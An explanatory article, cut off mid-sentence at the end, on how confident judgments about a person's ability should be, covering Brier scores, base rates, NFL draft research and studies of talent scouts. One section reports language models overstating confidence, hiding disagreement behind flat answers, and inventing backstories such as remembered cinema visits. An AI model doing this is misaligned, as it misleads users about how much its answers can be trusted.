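# How confident an AI system should sound when it judges a person's ability or character

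## What does calibration mean when the subject is a person?

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. If someone makes a hundred statements at 70% confidence, about seventy should be true. Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting, where a forecaster states a chance of rain every evening and learns a day later whether it rained. Psychologists use the idea to study human judgement, and computer scientists now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

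People ask AI systems whether a young athlete will succeed, whether a job candidate is able, whether their own writing shows talent, and whether they can trust a new business partner. Any answer conveys some degree of confidence, even if it doesn't include a number. On general questions, that confidence has tended to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, and found that the models' confidence averaged 88% while 79% of their answers were right. Most of those questions had an answer key, but a judgment about a person often doesn't, so it helps to start with what such a judgment means.

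### What an answer can claim

Suppose a football coach gives a language model some notes and a season's statistics for a 17-year-old midfielder, and asks whether the boy will turn professional. The reply may mix four kinds of claim, often in a single paragraph.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of past performance | "He completed 84% of his passes this season." | The match records, today |
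| Comparison | "He passes better than most midfielders his age." | A measure of passing and a named group of midfielders |
| Trait claim | "He is a gifted player." | Nothing, until people agree on what counts as gifted |
| Forecast | "He will sign a professional contract before he turns 21." | The contract records, four years on |

The forecast in the table is easy to score because it specifies an event and a date. "He'll make it" specifies neither, so a coach could later defend it or abandon it. Trait claims are even harder to score because they attribute a lasting disposition to someone, which covers all the matches he has yet to play as well as those people have seen. Calling him "talented" also leaves open whether the comparison is with the other boys in his team or with every registered player of his age, and by when the talent should show. Once someone settles those questions, the trait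 claim becomes a comparison or a forecast, which can be scored.

Even when people agree on the event to predict, it may measure something other than ability. Bergkamp, Niessen and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Issues in Soccer Talent Identification Research*, reviewed studies that try to predict which young players will excel. Most of the studies used the level a player had reached, or whether a club had selected him, as the outcome to predict. Coaches decide these outcomes, and they systematically favour boys who mature early or were born early in the year. A model that correctly forecasts who gets a contract is therefore forecasting the habits of clubs as well as the ability of players. This is fine for the coach who asked about a contract, unless he reads the answer as a finding about talent.

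### One outcome settles very little

Suppose the model gives the midfielder a 10% chance of signing a contract, and four years later he signs one. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, since one in ten such players should sign, and his failure to sign would not have shown that it was right. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that nobody can directly measure one individual's probability, because the event does not repeat.

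An examiner can collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, stresses that this comparison doesn't require believing that each person has a "true" probability. One of his examples is a violence-risk instrument that sorts offenders into nine categories. A forecaster who knows only the category is calibrated when the probability they give for each category matches the reoffending rate within it.

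Overconfidence is stated confidence that exceeds the share of claims that prove right. (Psychologists also use the word for people who overrate their own ability or rank, which is a different failing.) Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age and asked for the age at death. When the guess had to fall within one year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, the models were underconfident, at 80.5% against 92.0%. Their confidence was higher when the task was easier, but the difference was too small.

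A judgment about the midfielder naturally starts with the base rate, the share of comparable people for whom the outcome occurs. In a study by Höner and colleagues (2017), tabulated by Bergkamp and colleagues, 89 of 14,178 players tested at under-12 level had become professionals eight to ten years later, or about 0.6%. The rate must be higher for a 17-year-old already in a professional club's academy, as Bergkamp and colleagues point out for strongly preselected older players generally. They also concede that base rates are hard to get from data, and suggest asking several coaches for a plausible range.

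But this boy could be compared with other 17-year-old club players, with academy players, with academy midfielders or, if his father is famous, with academy midfielders who have famous fathers. Each group gives a different number. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) applies it to the risk scores that algorithms assign to individuals. Adding detail does not solve the problem. Dawid imagines estimating the chance that a man called Sam will die within a year by matching him with others on age, sex, smoking, diet and so on. Matching on more traits leaves fewer people in the group, until only Sam remains.

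Dawid concludes that an individual's risk is always relative to the information someone has used. A coach who has watched forty matches may put the boy's chances at 30% while a model with a page of statistics puts them at 5%, and both may be well calibrated over their many forecasts. So a percentage about a person is much easier to interpret when it is stated with the group and evidence behind it.

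### Scoring a scout

The usual way to grade probabilities goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For yes-or-no outcomes the modern version of the Brier score is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability for person $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original counted the error once for "yes" and again for "no", so his figures are twice as large.)

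Suppose a scout gives each of ten prospects a 90% chance of success, and five succeed. The penalty is $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ for each success and $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ for each failure, for an average of 0.41. A scout who gives all ten a 50% chance averages 0.25, because the penalty is the same whether a prospect succeeds or fails.

The score alone does not reveal what went wrong. In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, split it into parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Put all the people who received the same stated probability $P_k$ into one group. Let $n_k$ be the size of that group, $\bar{y}_k$ the share of it that succeeded, and $\bar{y}$ the share that succeeded overall. Then

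$$B = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}$$

Calibration error is the gap between what the scout stated and what happened. Resolution is how far the forecasts separate people who turn out differently, and it is subtracted because it improves the score. Outcome uncertainty depends only on how mixed the results were, so no scout can change it. If half the prospects succeed, it is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

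Two more scouts show why the split is useful. Both divide the ten prospects into the same two groups of five. Four prospects succeed in the group the scouts favour and one in the other.

| What the scout states | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% for the favoured five, 0% for the rest | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
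| 80% for the favoured five, 20% for the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The scout who deals only in certainties is overconfident, and she still beats the man who says 50% every time, because she can tell players apart. Her fault is also the easier one to repair. Anyone with a long enough record of her verdicts could read her "certain" as 80% and her "no chance" as 20%, which brings the score down to 0.16. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, make the same point: statistics can correct calibration after the fact, but cannot add resolution that was never there. (Ten prospects are far too few to judge a real scout by. The arithmetic is the same for a thousand.)

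### The trouble with quoting the average

If half of all players succeed, a scout who gives every player a 50% chance has no calibration error, but his forecasts don't help a coach who has to choose one player. Dawid gives a similar example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains on half of all days. The forecaster appears perfectly calibrated even if it rains on strictly alternate days, which is an easy pattern to notice.

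Dawid's remedy is to check calibration again within subgroups that the forecaster could have recognised from his own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. The same test works for scouts. Suppose the scout knows that some of the ten prospects already train with the first team, and nearly all of those players succeed. His 50% forecast was far too low for that group.

The problem is even harder to see when the outcome is rare. A forecaster who had given every child in the Höner study a 0.6% chance of turning professional would have had a Brier score of about 0.006, which looks close to perfect, without identifying any of the 89 who did. A low Brier score on a rare outcome therefore means little until it is compared with the score for quoting the base rate.

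The base rate is still a reasonable answer. Brier advised forecasters with no skill at telling one occasion from another to state the base rate, and a model that knows only a boy's age and sport can't honestly do better, though the coach shouldn't treat the result as an assessment of his midfielder in particular.

### Where resolution comes from

To do better than the average, a judge needs evidence that distinguishes one person from another. The standard measure of such evidence is validity, the correlation (written *r*) between an assessment and the later outcome it is meant to predict. If coaches' ratings of players at 17 had no relation to how well they play at 25, *r* would be 0; if the ratings lined up perfectly with later performance, it would be 1. For predictions about young players several years ahead, Bergkamp and colleagues regard 0.4 as relatively high. In their worked example,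 where 1% of children have the ability to reach the elite and a programme takes the top 5%, an *r* of 0.4 raises the success rate among those chosen to only 5.3%. The weaker the evidence, the closer an estimate about one person should stay to the group average, an adjustment called shrinkage.

Inter-rater reliability is how far two judges of the same person agree. If two scouts watch the same match and one rates the midfielder 8 out of 10 while the other gives him 4, at least one rating reflects something besides the player. Agreement is no proof of accuracy, though. Two scouts who both favour early-maturing boys will agree nicely and share the mistake. (Meteorologists, confusingly, use "reliability" for calibration.)

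Range restriction lowers the correlation researchers observe when they can follow up only people who have already been selected. Bergkamp and colleagues illustrate it with a study by le Gall and colleagues (2010) of boys in a national football academy, some of whom later became internationals or professionals while others stayed amateurs. Among the under-16s, sprint times differed little between the groups. This doesn't show that speed is unimportant in football, because the academy had probably picked fast boys and then trained them all the same way, leaving little difference in speed among them.

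A weak correlation from academy data understates how much one can infer from an ordinary eleven-year-old's speed. But if the coach's midfielder is in an academy, he has already been through its selection process, and the weaker figure may well be the right one for comparing him with his teammates.

### Numbers, hedges and tone

A scout in the examples above always states a percentage, but language models rarely do unless asked, and they convey certainty in other ways. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) distinguishes explicit markers, which are either numbers ("I am 100% confident") or phrases ("I'm very sure that"), from implicit ones such as an authoritative tone or extensive detail. Models can therefore convey confidence through three channels, which are numbers, hedging words and tone.

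A stated number is the easiest expression of confidence to score, but that doesn't make it trustworthy. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several ways of measuring a model's certainty on multiple-choice questions. The model's internal probabilities were the best calibrated. Verbalised confidence, the certainty a model states in its output, was less well calibrated, and numbers were the worst, behind hedging words.

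Hedges are hard to score because readers take "probably" to mean a range of probabilities rather than a single value. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 answers such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" from their analysis because they had not decided in advance how to grade them.

Tone is the hardest to define, but it still influences readers. The models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested often added invented backstories to trivia answers, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema. After the researchers trained the models to account for a listener's reaction, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. A model given only a spreadsheet about the midfielder could similarly write a paragraph about his composure under pressure and his eye for a pass.

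In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define the decisiveness of a statement as the probability a reader would assign to it from the wording alone. By that measure, a flat answer such as "Yes, he will turn professional" expresses very high confidence, even without a number or any other marker of certainty. They compare decisiveness with the model's consistency, which they measure by asking the same question twenty more times and counting contradictions. If the coach's question drew twelve yeses and eight noes, a flat yes would hide the disagreement. The GPT and Gemini models they tested routinely hid such disagreement, and did not hedge at all under an ordinary prompt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports much the same for models from 2023. Only 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt,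 compared with 65% when the prompt explicitly asked for one. Newer models may hedge more, but the definition still applies to them.

Philosophers disagree about how much confidence an assertion commits a speaker to. A common view is that one should assert only what one knows. Mandelkern and Dorst argue in *Assertion Is Weak* (2022) that the standard is much lower, no higher than for belief, which on their account requires relatively little confidence. If they are right, "he will turn professional" expresses less confidence than it seems to, though a one-in-a-hundred chance would hardly justify saying it. But the coach has only the wording to go on. If he takes each flat yes as a certainty, a model that says yes to all ten of the prospects above, five of whom succeed, gets a Brier score of 0.50, worse than the scout who said 90%.

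## How well do sports drafts predict success, and are teams overconfident?

Professional sports teams in North America stake a lot of money on forecasts about young players, and anyone can check how those forecasts turned out. In a draft, the teams of a league take turns choosing from the year's new players, and a player can then sign only with the team that chose him. Most of the research covers the National Football League (NFL), the top league in American football, which has held a draft since 1936. The draft now has seven rounds. Each of the 32 teams starts with one pick per round, and the team with last season's worst record goes first. A team that uses the third pick on a linebacker is in effect forecasting that he will do well, and better than the linebackers it passes over.

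If experts can forecast individual success anywhere, they should be able to do it in the NFL draft. Massey and Thaler (2005) point out in *Overconfidence vs. Market Efficiency in the National Football League* that teams see how the players they passed over turn out, because those players go on to play for rivals, whereas employers rarely find out what a rejected applicant would have achieved. Teams also know far more about their candidates than most employers do. They have watched the candidates play the same game at university for years, and they test their speed and strength before the draft. Mistakes are expensive, because the league caps what each team may spend on players.

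Some famous draft picks matched how well the players turned out, and others didn't. In 1998, people debated whether Peyton Manning or Ryan Leaf was the better young quarterback. Manning was picked first and became one of the best players in the league, while Leaf was picked second and flopped. Tom Brady, whom Massey and Thaler rank with Manning as one of the two best quarterbacks of recent years, wasn't picked until 199th. To get beyond anecdotes, Massey and Thaler compared thousands of players.

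### Is the first linebacker better than the second?

Massey and Thaler followed all 3,114 players drafted from 1991 to 2002 for an average of 4.8 years. They compared each player with the next one chosen at his position, checking which of the two started more games per season and which more often made the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game. A tie counted as half a win. If teams couldn't tell players apart, the higher pick would win 50% of the time.

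| The higher pick, compared with | Starts more games | Makes more Pro Bowls |
|---|---|---|
| the next player at his position, all rounds | 53% | 51% |
| the next player at his position, first round | 58% | 55% |
| the fourth player after him, all rounds | 58% | about the same as for the next player |
| the fourth player after him, first round | 69% | about the same as for the next player |

The published version, *The Loser's Curse* (Massey and Thaler, 2013), uses data up to the 2008 season and gives a single figure of 52% across all rounds and positions.

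The Pro Bowl column makes teams look worse at spotting stars than they are. Very few players ever make the Pro Bowl, so most pairs tie at zero, and each tie pulls the figure towards 50%. For example, if 90% of pairs tied, a figure of 51% would mean that the higher pick won 60% of the untied pairs. Ties matter much less for starts. Even if half of those pairs tied, a figure of 53% would mean that the higher pick won only 56% of the untied pairs.

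A general manager (the executive who runs a team's draft) has good reason to be about 58% sure that his first-round linebacker will start more games than the next linebacker drafted. If he is 80% sure every time but right 58% of the time, his Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% every time.

### Large gaps and small ones

Draft order is much more informative when two players are picked far apart. In the 2005 paper, first-round picks started an average of 8.8 of the season's 16 games, and seventh-round picks started 1.2. In the 2013 version, the first 25 picks accounted for half of all the Pro Bowl seasons that players had in their first five years. Massey and Thaler conclude that draft order provides good information "in the large" but very little "in the small".

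Even a first-round pick is risky. Over their first five years, first-round players had more seasons without a single start (15.3%) than seasons in the Pro Bowl (12.8%).

Shaffer and Shaffer found much the same pattern among 2,544 players from more recent drafts, held between 2011 and 2020. They used grades from Pro Football Focus, a company that scores every player on every play. Both the grades and players' time in the league generally fell from one round to the next, though rounds four and five were indistinguishable. Within rounds, they found no difference between the top, middle and bottom thirds. For the grades, the evidence favoured "no difference" by about 30 to 1. The last twelve picks of the first round averaged 63.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the first twelve of the second round averaged 64.4.

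The evidence is weaker within the first round alone, where most of the money is. There the odds in favour of "no difference" were 8.5 to 1 for grades and about 2 to 1 for years in the league. Shaffer and Shaffer class the second figure as anecdotal evidence.

They also write that the way the NFL values picks is "not correlated at all with player performance", although they had just found clear differences between rounds. The quote refers to changes from each pick to the next. They tested whether a big drop in a pick's official value, say from pick 1 to pick 2, went with a big drop in the players' grades, and it didn't (the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.09).

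Rough arithmetic shows why this test could hardly have come out otherwise. Suppose grades fall steadily by 20 points over the first 160 picks, or an eighth of a point per pick. Ten drafts supply only ten players for each pick number, and players' grades had a standard deviation of about 10 points in the groups for which Shaffer and Shaffer report it. Luck alone would then typically shift the difference between two neighbouring averages by four or five points. Pick-to-pick changes would therefore be almost pure noise, even if draft order predicted performance quite well between picks further apart.

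### High picks get more chances

Coaches decide who starts, and they know which players were high picks. The best-known evidence that this knowledge affects their decisions comes from basketball. Massey and Thaler cite two studies of the National Basketball Association (NBA), by Staw and Hoang (1995) and Camerer and Weber (1999), which found that players drafted early got more playing time than their performance justified. The usual explanation is that teams are reluctant to give up on a player in whom they have publicly invested a lot. However, *Sunk Costs and the NBA* (2013) notes that the earlier studies accounted less completely for time lost to injury and suspension.

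Massey and Thaler think the same bias is likely in football. If so, some of the higher picks' advantage in starts comes from coaches being more patient with them, and teams are even worse at separating similar players than the 53% suggests. They add that Pro Bowl selection depends partly on popularity, which also favours well-known early picks.

This may be part of the reason why Massey and Thaler's 69% looks so much better than the flat first-round grades in Shaffer and Shaffer's data. Starts measure opportunity as well as quality, whereas the grades mostly measure how well someone plays once he is on the field. (The grades aren't entirely free of the problem, because Shaffer and Shaffer assigned a low fixed grade to players who hardly appeared.)

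It also means that a forecast about a person can help make itself come true. A team that expects a lot from a player gives him more games, he develops, and the scouts who recommended him look like better judges than they were. Nobody can fully separate the scouts' judgment from the effect of the extra games by looking at who succeeded.

### What teams pay to choose first

A team that can't tell similar players apart isn't necessarily overconfident. Its general manager might know that his choice between two linebackers is nearly a coin flip. We can't call him overconfident without knowing how sure he was. Teams don't publish probabilities, so Massey and Thaler tried to infer teams' confidence from what they give up to get players.

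Teams can trade picks. In 2004 the New York Giants held the fourth pick and wanted the quarterback Eli Manning, whom they expected to go first. To trade up for him, they gave up a third-round pick that year and a first-round and a fifth-round pick the next. They could instead have moved down to seventh, where they expected to get Ben Roethlisberger, the third-rated quarterback, and received an extra second-round pick. Choosing Manning over Roethlisberger therefore left them with four fewer picks.

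Massey and Thaler collected 276 such trades from 1988 to 2004. They assumed that the two sides of each trade were worth the same, and described the value of pick number $t$, relative to the first pick, with the curve

$$v(t) = e^{-\lambda (t-1)^{\beta}}$$

The 213 trades that involved only the current year's picks gave $\lambda = 0.148$ and $\beta = 0.70$. On that curve, the 10th pick is worth 50% of the first, the 20th is worth 31% and the 30th is worth 21%. If teams could not forecast at all, every pick would be equally valuable and the curve would be flat. A steep curve makes sense only if players differ a lot and teams can tell in advance which are better.

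But teams also have to pay the players, and early picks earn much more. So the next step is to work out what a drafted player is worth to his team after his salary. Massey and Thaler estimated this from veterans, who can sell their services to any team. If regular starters at a position earn about $5 million a year on the open market, then a young player who starts regularly at that position provides about $5 million of performance. Subtracting what the team actually pays him leaves the surplus. The 2013 version gives these averages per player and season, in 2008 dollars:

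| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Value of performance | $4.10 million | $2.53 million |
| Pay | $3.08 million | $1.36 million |
| Surplus | $1.02 million | $1.17 million |

First-round players are better, but they are so much more expensive that second-round players leave their teams with more. The final step compares surplus with trade prices. If teams wanted to maximise surplus and judged it correctly, the price $M$ of any two picks $i$ and $j$ should be in proportion to the surplus $S$ they can expect from them:

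$$\frac{M_i}{M_j} = \frac{E(S_i)}{E(S_j)}$$

The price of a pick falls by roughly three quarters over the first round, while the expected surplus rises. The first pick brings the best player on average but the smallest surplus of any pick in the round. Massey and Thaler call this the loser's curse, because the first pick goes to the worst team.

They interpret the steep prices as overconfidence because teams pay as if they could tell good players from great ones far better than they can. They had predicted this from laboratory findings, including that people tend to make forecasts too extreme for the evidence and that the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the most (the winner's curse).

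The two versions of Massey and Thaler's paper differ on whether teams were learning. In the 2005 version, the curve got steeper, with the 10th pick falling from 60% of the first pick's value before 1997 to 39% afterwards. In the 2013 version, which used more trades and different periods, the curve got flatter, with the 10th pick rising from 45% in 1993–2000 to 59% in 2001–2008. Massey and Thaler took this as a sign of slow learning. The basic mismatch between price and surplus appears in both versions.

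A second test doesn't use dollar values. Massey and Thaler constructed 8,526 hypothetical trades from the 1991 to 2004 drafts, in which a team gives up a first-round pick for two later ones at the going rate. The team would have gained 5.4 starts per season on average, with no overall loss of Pro Bowls. Two players will usually start more games than one, and when Massey and Thaler counted only the better of the two, the advantage was much smaller. That player beat the original on starts or Pro Bowls, without being worse on the other, 48% of the time, and the original came out ahead by the same standard 40% of the time. The trade is still a good deal for the team trading down, since the replacement costs almost 50% less.

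### What a price can show about a belief

Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, find the same surplus pattern in data from 2013 to 2023 but dispute that it shows teams are irrational. That conclusion assumes teams should care about average surplus, and a team might reasonably care more about its chance of landing an elite player. When Brill and Wyner value picks by that chance, with the bar for "elite" at 19.7% of a team's salary cap, what teams trade for them looks about right.

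Suppose an early pick has a 10% chance of producing a star, and each of two later picks has a 4% chance. Together, the two later picks have slightly less than an 8% chance of producing at least one star. They will probably deliver more starts and more surplus, but a team that thinks it needs a star to win a championship should still prefer the early pick.

Draft prices alone can't show whether teams are overconfident, because a price reflects both how likely a team thinks success is and how much it values success. Suppose the true chance of a star is 10%. One team knows this and values a star at $20 million. Another team believes the chance is 20% and values a star at $10 million. Both will pay $2 million for the pick, but only the second is overconfident. Brill and Wyner explain the prices they study by a taste for stars, but concede that overconfident managers could produce the same prices.

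Massey and Thaler had anticipated part of this objection. When they raised the value of the very best players, about seven a season, by 50% and then by 100%, surplus still rose through the first round. When they raised every player's value by 50%, surplus fell over the round, but only by about 20%, while trade prices fell by roughly 75%. They also doubt that one player can transform a football team, which has 22 starters. (The case for giving up more to get a star is stronger in basketball, which has five players a side.) Trade prices could still make sense for a team that cares about almost nothing except stars. Draft prices can't show whether a team should care that much about stars, because that depends on how teams win championships.

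Trades of draft picks can also reflect things that have little to do with forecasts of players' success. In 1991 Mike McCoy, a part-owner of the Dallas Cowboys, drew up a list of pick values from a few years of past trades to describe how teams had been valuing picks. Staff who changed jobs took the list with them, and it became the league standard. A manager who follows the list may just be avoiding an argument with fans. Teams also give up a great deal of draft value next year for a little now. The 2013 version of "The Loser's Curse" estimates the implied interest rate at 136% a year. It is hard to tell whether this impatience comes from the owners or their managers.

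A team's circumstances also affect its decisions. Zhou and Guan (2026), in *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics*, imagine two basketball managers with the same estimate of a player's contribution. One runs a strong team with plenty of reserves, and the other has a few stars, a weak bench and little room left under the league's spending rules. They can sensibly make different decisions about the player, so an observer who sees only their offers might wrongly conclude that they disagree about how good he is.

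When a team trades up to draft a player, it usually wants him in particular. Massey and Thaler compared 221 such players with 3,409 others. The players teams traded up for did no better than their place in the draft would predict, apart from small differences that could easily be chance. Some of these teams may simply have needed someone at that playing position, but if their enthusiasm had reflected real private knowledge, the players should have done better than predicted.

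Massey and Thaler report in a footnote that scouts predict exceptional NFL careers more often than players go on to have them, and that among the predicted superstars, higher ratings didn't go with better performance. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, but they give no numbers, so it is hard to know how large the error was. Overconfidence is probably part of the reason teams trade so much for early picks, but we can't tell from the trades how overconfident teams are.

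### Does any team pick better than the rest?

*Flipping Coins in the War Room* (Massey, 2011) tested whether some teams draft better than others by comparing each player's starts over his first five years with the long-run average for his pick number. Teams that beat the average in one draft were no more likely to beat it in the next. The correlation across the 1991 to 2006 drafts was −0.14, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

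The sportswriter Neil Paine, in *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft*, also found no correlation between how well teams drafted from one year to the next in the 2014 to 2023 drafts. The Kansas City Chiefs drafted best in that decade after being mediocre at best in the previous one. The Seattle Seahawks, who led the previous decade, were nothing special in the later one.

Massey grants that drafting clearly takes skill, and the differences between rounds prove it. But all the teams watch the same games and attend the same player tests. If they are about equally good at using that information, the draft order already reflects most of what they know, and luck explains most of the differences between teams' results. The statistical tests could also miss small real differences in skill, because a team drafts only about seven players a year and one player like Tom Brady can change its whole record.

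Paine calls the draft an efficient market, meaning that no team reliably gets more out of its picks than others get from the same picks. That can be true even if Massey and Thaler are also right, because their criticism is about how much teams give up to move from one pick to another.

### Odds for every pick

If no team reliably beats the average for its picks, that average can serve as the base rate for any newly drafted player. In 2026 the NFL, with two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, published a chart based on players from 1997 to 2023 that shows, for each pick, the chance that a player becomes a superstar, an elite player, a reliable starter, a role player, a backup or someone who only fills out the squad.

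Early in the first round, a team is very likely to get at least a reliable starter, but by the end of the round the chance is about 50%. The chance of getting a superstar drops quickly over the first two rounds and is tiny but never zero after that. The traditional trade values for picks fall more steeply than the chart's curve for superstars, and far more steeply than its curve for starters. This counts somewhat against Brill and Wyner's explanation of those values, although a stricter definition of a superstar would probably give a steeper curve.

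One weakness of the chart is that it sorts players by their average ratings in the video game *Madden* over their third to fifth seasons. The people who set those ratings presumably know who was a celebrated first-round pick, so a player's reputation could raise his rating, just as it gets him extra games. Waiting until the third season should reduce this problem, since by then they have seen him play, but it may not remove it.

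The odds also describe all players taken at a given pick as a group, so a team that knows its new player has a bad knee should give him lower odds than those on the chart. How much lower depends on how well a doctor's report on a knee predicts a career.

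## How accurate are scouts, coaches and interviewers, and how sure are they?

A draft pick is an organisation's decision, based only partly on scouts' opinions. To measure how well individual experts judge people, researchers have to record each expert's opinion and then wait years to see who was right. Two German studies did this with young athletes. Research on hiring includes experiments that asked the judges how sure they were, which research on sport mostly lacks.

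### Picking future professionals

In 2001, 68 girls aged 12 to 14 attended a talent camp for German handball. Ten years later, 16 of them were playing in Germany's top two leagues, which Schorer, Rienhoff and colleagues counted as success (*Long-Term Prognostic Validity of Talent Selections*, 2017).

At the end of the camp, coaches nominated the 14 best players for an all-star game. Two national coaches drew up a joint list, and five regional coaches each drew up a list with their assistants. They had watched the girls for days and could also see each girl's results on fitness and coordination tests. For comparison, 12 experienced amateur players and 12 novices who had never played handball later watched match videos from the camp and picked the girls who seemed most talented.

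Complete data exist for 58 of the girls, 14 of whom succeeded. (The last two columns follow from the error rates that Schorer and colleagues report.)

| Judges | Correct calls | Successes they found | Picks who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| National coaches | 79.3% | 7 of 14 | 7 of 12 |
| Regional coaches | 75.8% | 7 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Experienced players | 75.8% | 6 of 14 | 6 of 12 |
| Novices | 72.4% | 5 of 14 | 5 of 12 |
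| Someone who picks nobody | 75.9% | 0 of 14 | – |

The national coaches could clearly tell some of the girls apart, since 58% of their picks became professionals, against 15% of the girls they passed over. They look nearly useless in the first column because they judged only two more girls correctly than someone who picks nobody would.

How useful that ability is depends on how they express it. If a national coach had told each girl flatly that she would or wouldn't make it, the coach's Brier score would have been 0.21, worse than the 0.18 from giving every girl the base rate of 24%. If the coach had known from experience how often her picks work out, and had given 58% to the girls she picked and 15% to the rest, she would have scored 0.15.

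The small gap between coaches and novices is harder to interpret. The coaches had more information, and some of them went on to train the girls they had picked, which may have helped those girls succeed. Both should have widened the gap. But Schorer and colleagues pooled the nominations of the 12 novices and then chose the cutoff, in number of nominations, that best fitted the outcomes, which makes the novices look more accurate. They did the same for the experienced players and something similar for the regional coaches. In any case, with 58 girls, the difference between the national coaches and the novices is four correct calls.

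A formula based on the fitness and coordination tests got 85.2% right, but the researchers built it after they knew who had succeeded. The test that best separated the girls who succeeded from those who didn't involved hopping over a low beam while bouncing a ball on it, and nobody has checked whether it would work at another camp.

Two of the girls later played for the national team. One was a goalkeeper whom every coach had picked, and the other was a field player whom the national coaches and most of the regional coaches had not picked. The field player later said she started training hard after the first selection camps, so the coaches may have judged her correctly on what they could see at the time.

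### Coaches against stopwatches

In *Nationwide Subjective and Objective Assessments of Potential Talent Predictors*, Höner, Murr and colleagues (2021) followed a far larger group of players, 13,869 boys from the German football association's regional training centres. The boys were about 12 or 13 years old on average and among the best 4% of their age group. Coaches used a 16-page manual to rate each boy's kicking, endurance, tactical skills and psychosocial skills (such as motivation). The boys also took five tests, including a 20-metre sprint and a dribbling course. Three seasons later, 9% of them were in a professional club's youth academy.

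| Information used | Variation in outcomes explained |
|---|---|
| Coaches' ratings | 7–11% |
| Tests | 8–13% |
| Both | 15–20% |

The ranges cover four age groups, and the measure is a version of explained variance adapted to yes-or-no outcomes.

Of the coaches' ratings, the one for tactical skills best distinguished boys who later reached an academy from those who didn't. On average, the future academy players scored about three quarters of a standard deviation higher on it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a coach would have rated a future academy player above a randomly chosen other boy about 70% of the time. The sprint distinguished the two groups almost as well.

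Suppose an under-12 player has a 9% chance of reaching an academy. If his tactical rating were one standard deviation higher and everything else stayed the same, his chance would be about 14%. That difference helps a coach who has to choose between two boys, but it leaves a lot of doubt about either of them. Höner and colleagues conclude that neither the ratings nor the tests are good enough to decide individual cases on their own.

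Individually, the coaches' ratings separated the two groups of boys better than most of the tests did, but the tests combined explained more than the ratings combined in three of the four age groups. This is probably because the coaches' four ratings partly repeated the same opinion. Their ratings for kicking and tactical skills, for example, correlated at up to 0.79, while no two tests correlated above 0.51. Four ratings from one coach are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and so is a report that praises a boy's technique, tactics and attitude if all the praise came from one good impression.

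The outcome here is also a selection decision, which Bergkamp and colleagues identify as a weakness in most research on football talent. The training-centre coaches generally had no part in the academies' decisions, but they may favour the same kinds of players as the academies.

Coaches also seem better at spotting large differences than small ones. Dugdale and colleagues, in *A case study comparison of objective and subjective evaluation methods*, had 12 professional coaches rate the physical qualities of 80 young players, who also took fitness tests. According to Höner and colleagues, the ratings matched the tests only for players who did very well or very badly. Draft order has the same weakness, though drafting requires prediction and these coaches only had to judge the players' current fitness.

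### When two scouts watch the same player

Researchers can check whether scouts agree with each other without waiting ten years. *Disagreement between talent scouts (2023)* reports such a test with 83 Swiss scouts, all of whom had taken the Swiss football association's two-day course. Each scout watched footage of two selection tournaments for under-11s and ranked the 12 boys in each by who should enter a development programme first.

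The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The four groups of scouts scored between 0.02 and 0.09. None of these figures was statistically distinguishable from zero, so a boy's chance of selection depended heavily on which scout was watching. The scouts saw only four short matches per tournament, on video, and might well have agreed more after watching the same boys for a season.

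Scouts agree more about how good a player is now than about how good he will become. Sixteen scouts from a Dutch professional academy watched an under-13 match and rated three or four players each. They scored each player's current performance and his potential, meaning how well he would be playing in two years. Reliability, the share of variation in the scores that came from real differences between players, was 0.61 for current performance and 0.37 for potential. Both figures are rough because there were only 23 players. The two scores correlated at 0.81, so a scout's rating of a player's potential mostly reflected his rating of the player's current performance.

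Disagreement limits accuracy. If differences between players account for only part of the variation in a scout's scores, the rest can't help predict anything about the players. The highest validity the scores can reach is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

which is about 0.61 for the Dutch scouts' ratings of potential. The true figure is probably much lower, because scouts can agree with each other and still be wrong.

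A club can raise this limit by asking more scouts. If one scout's ratings have reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ independent scouts has reliability

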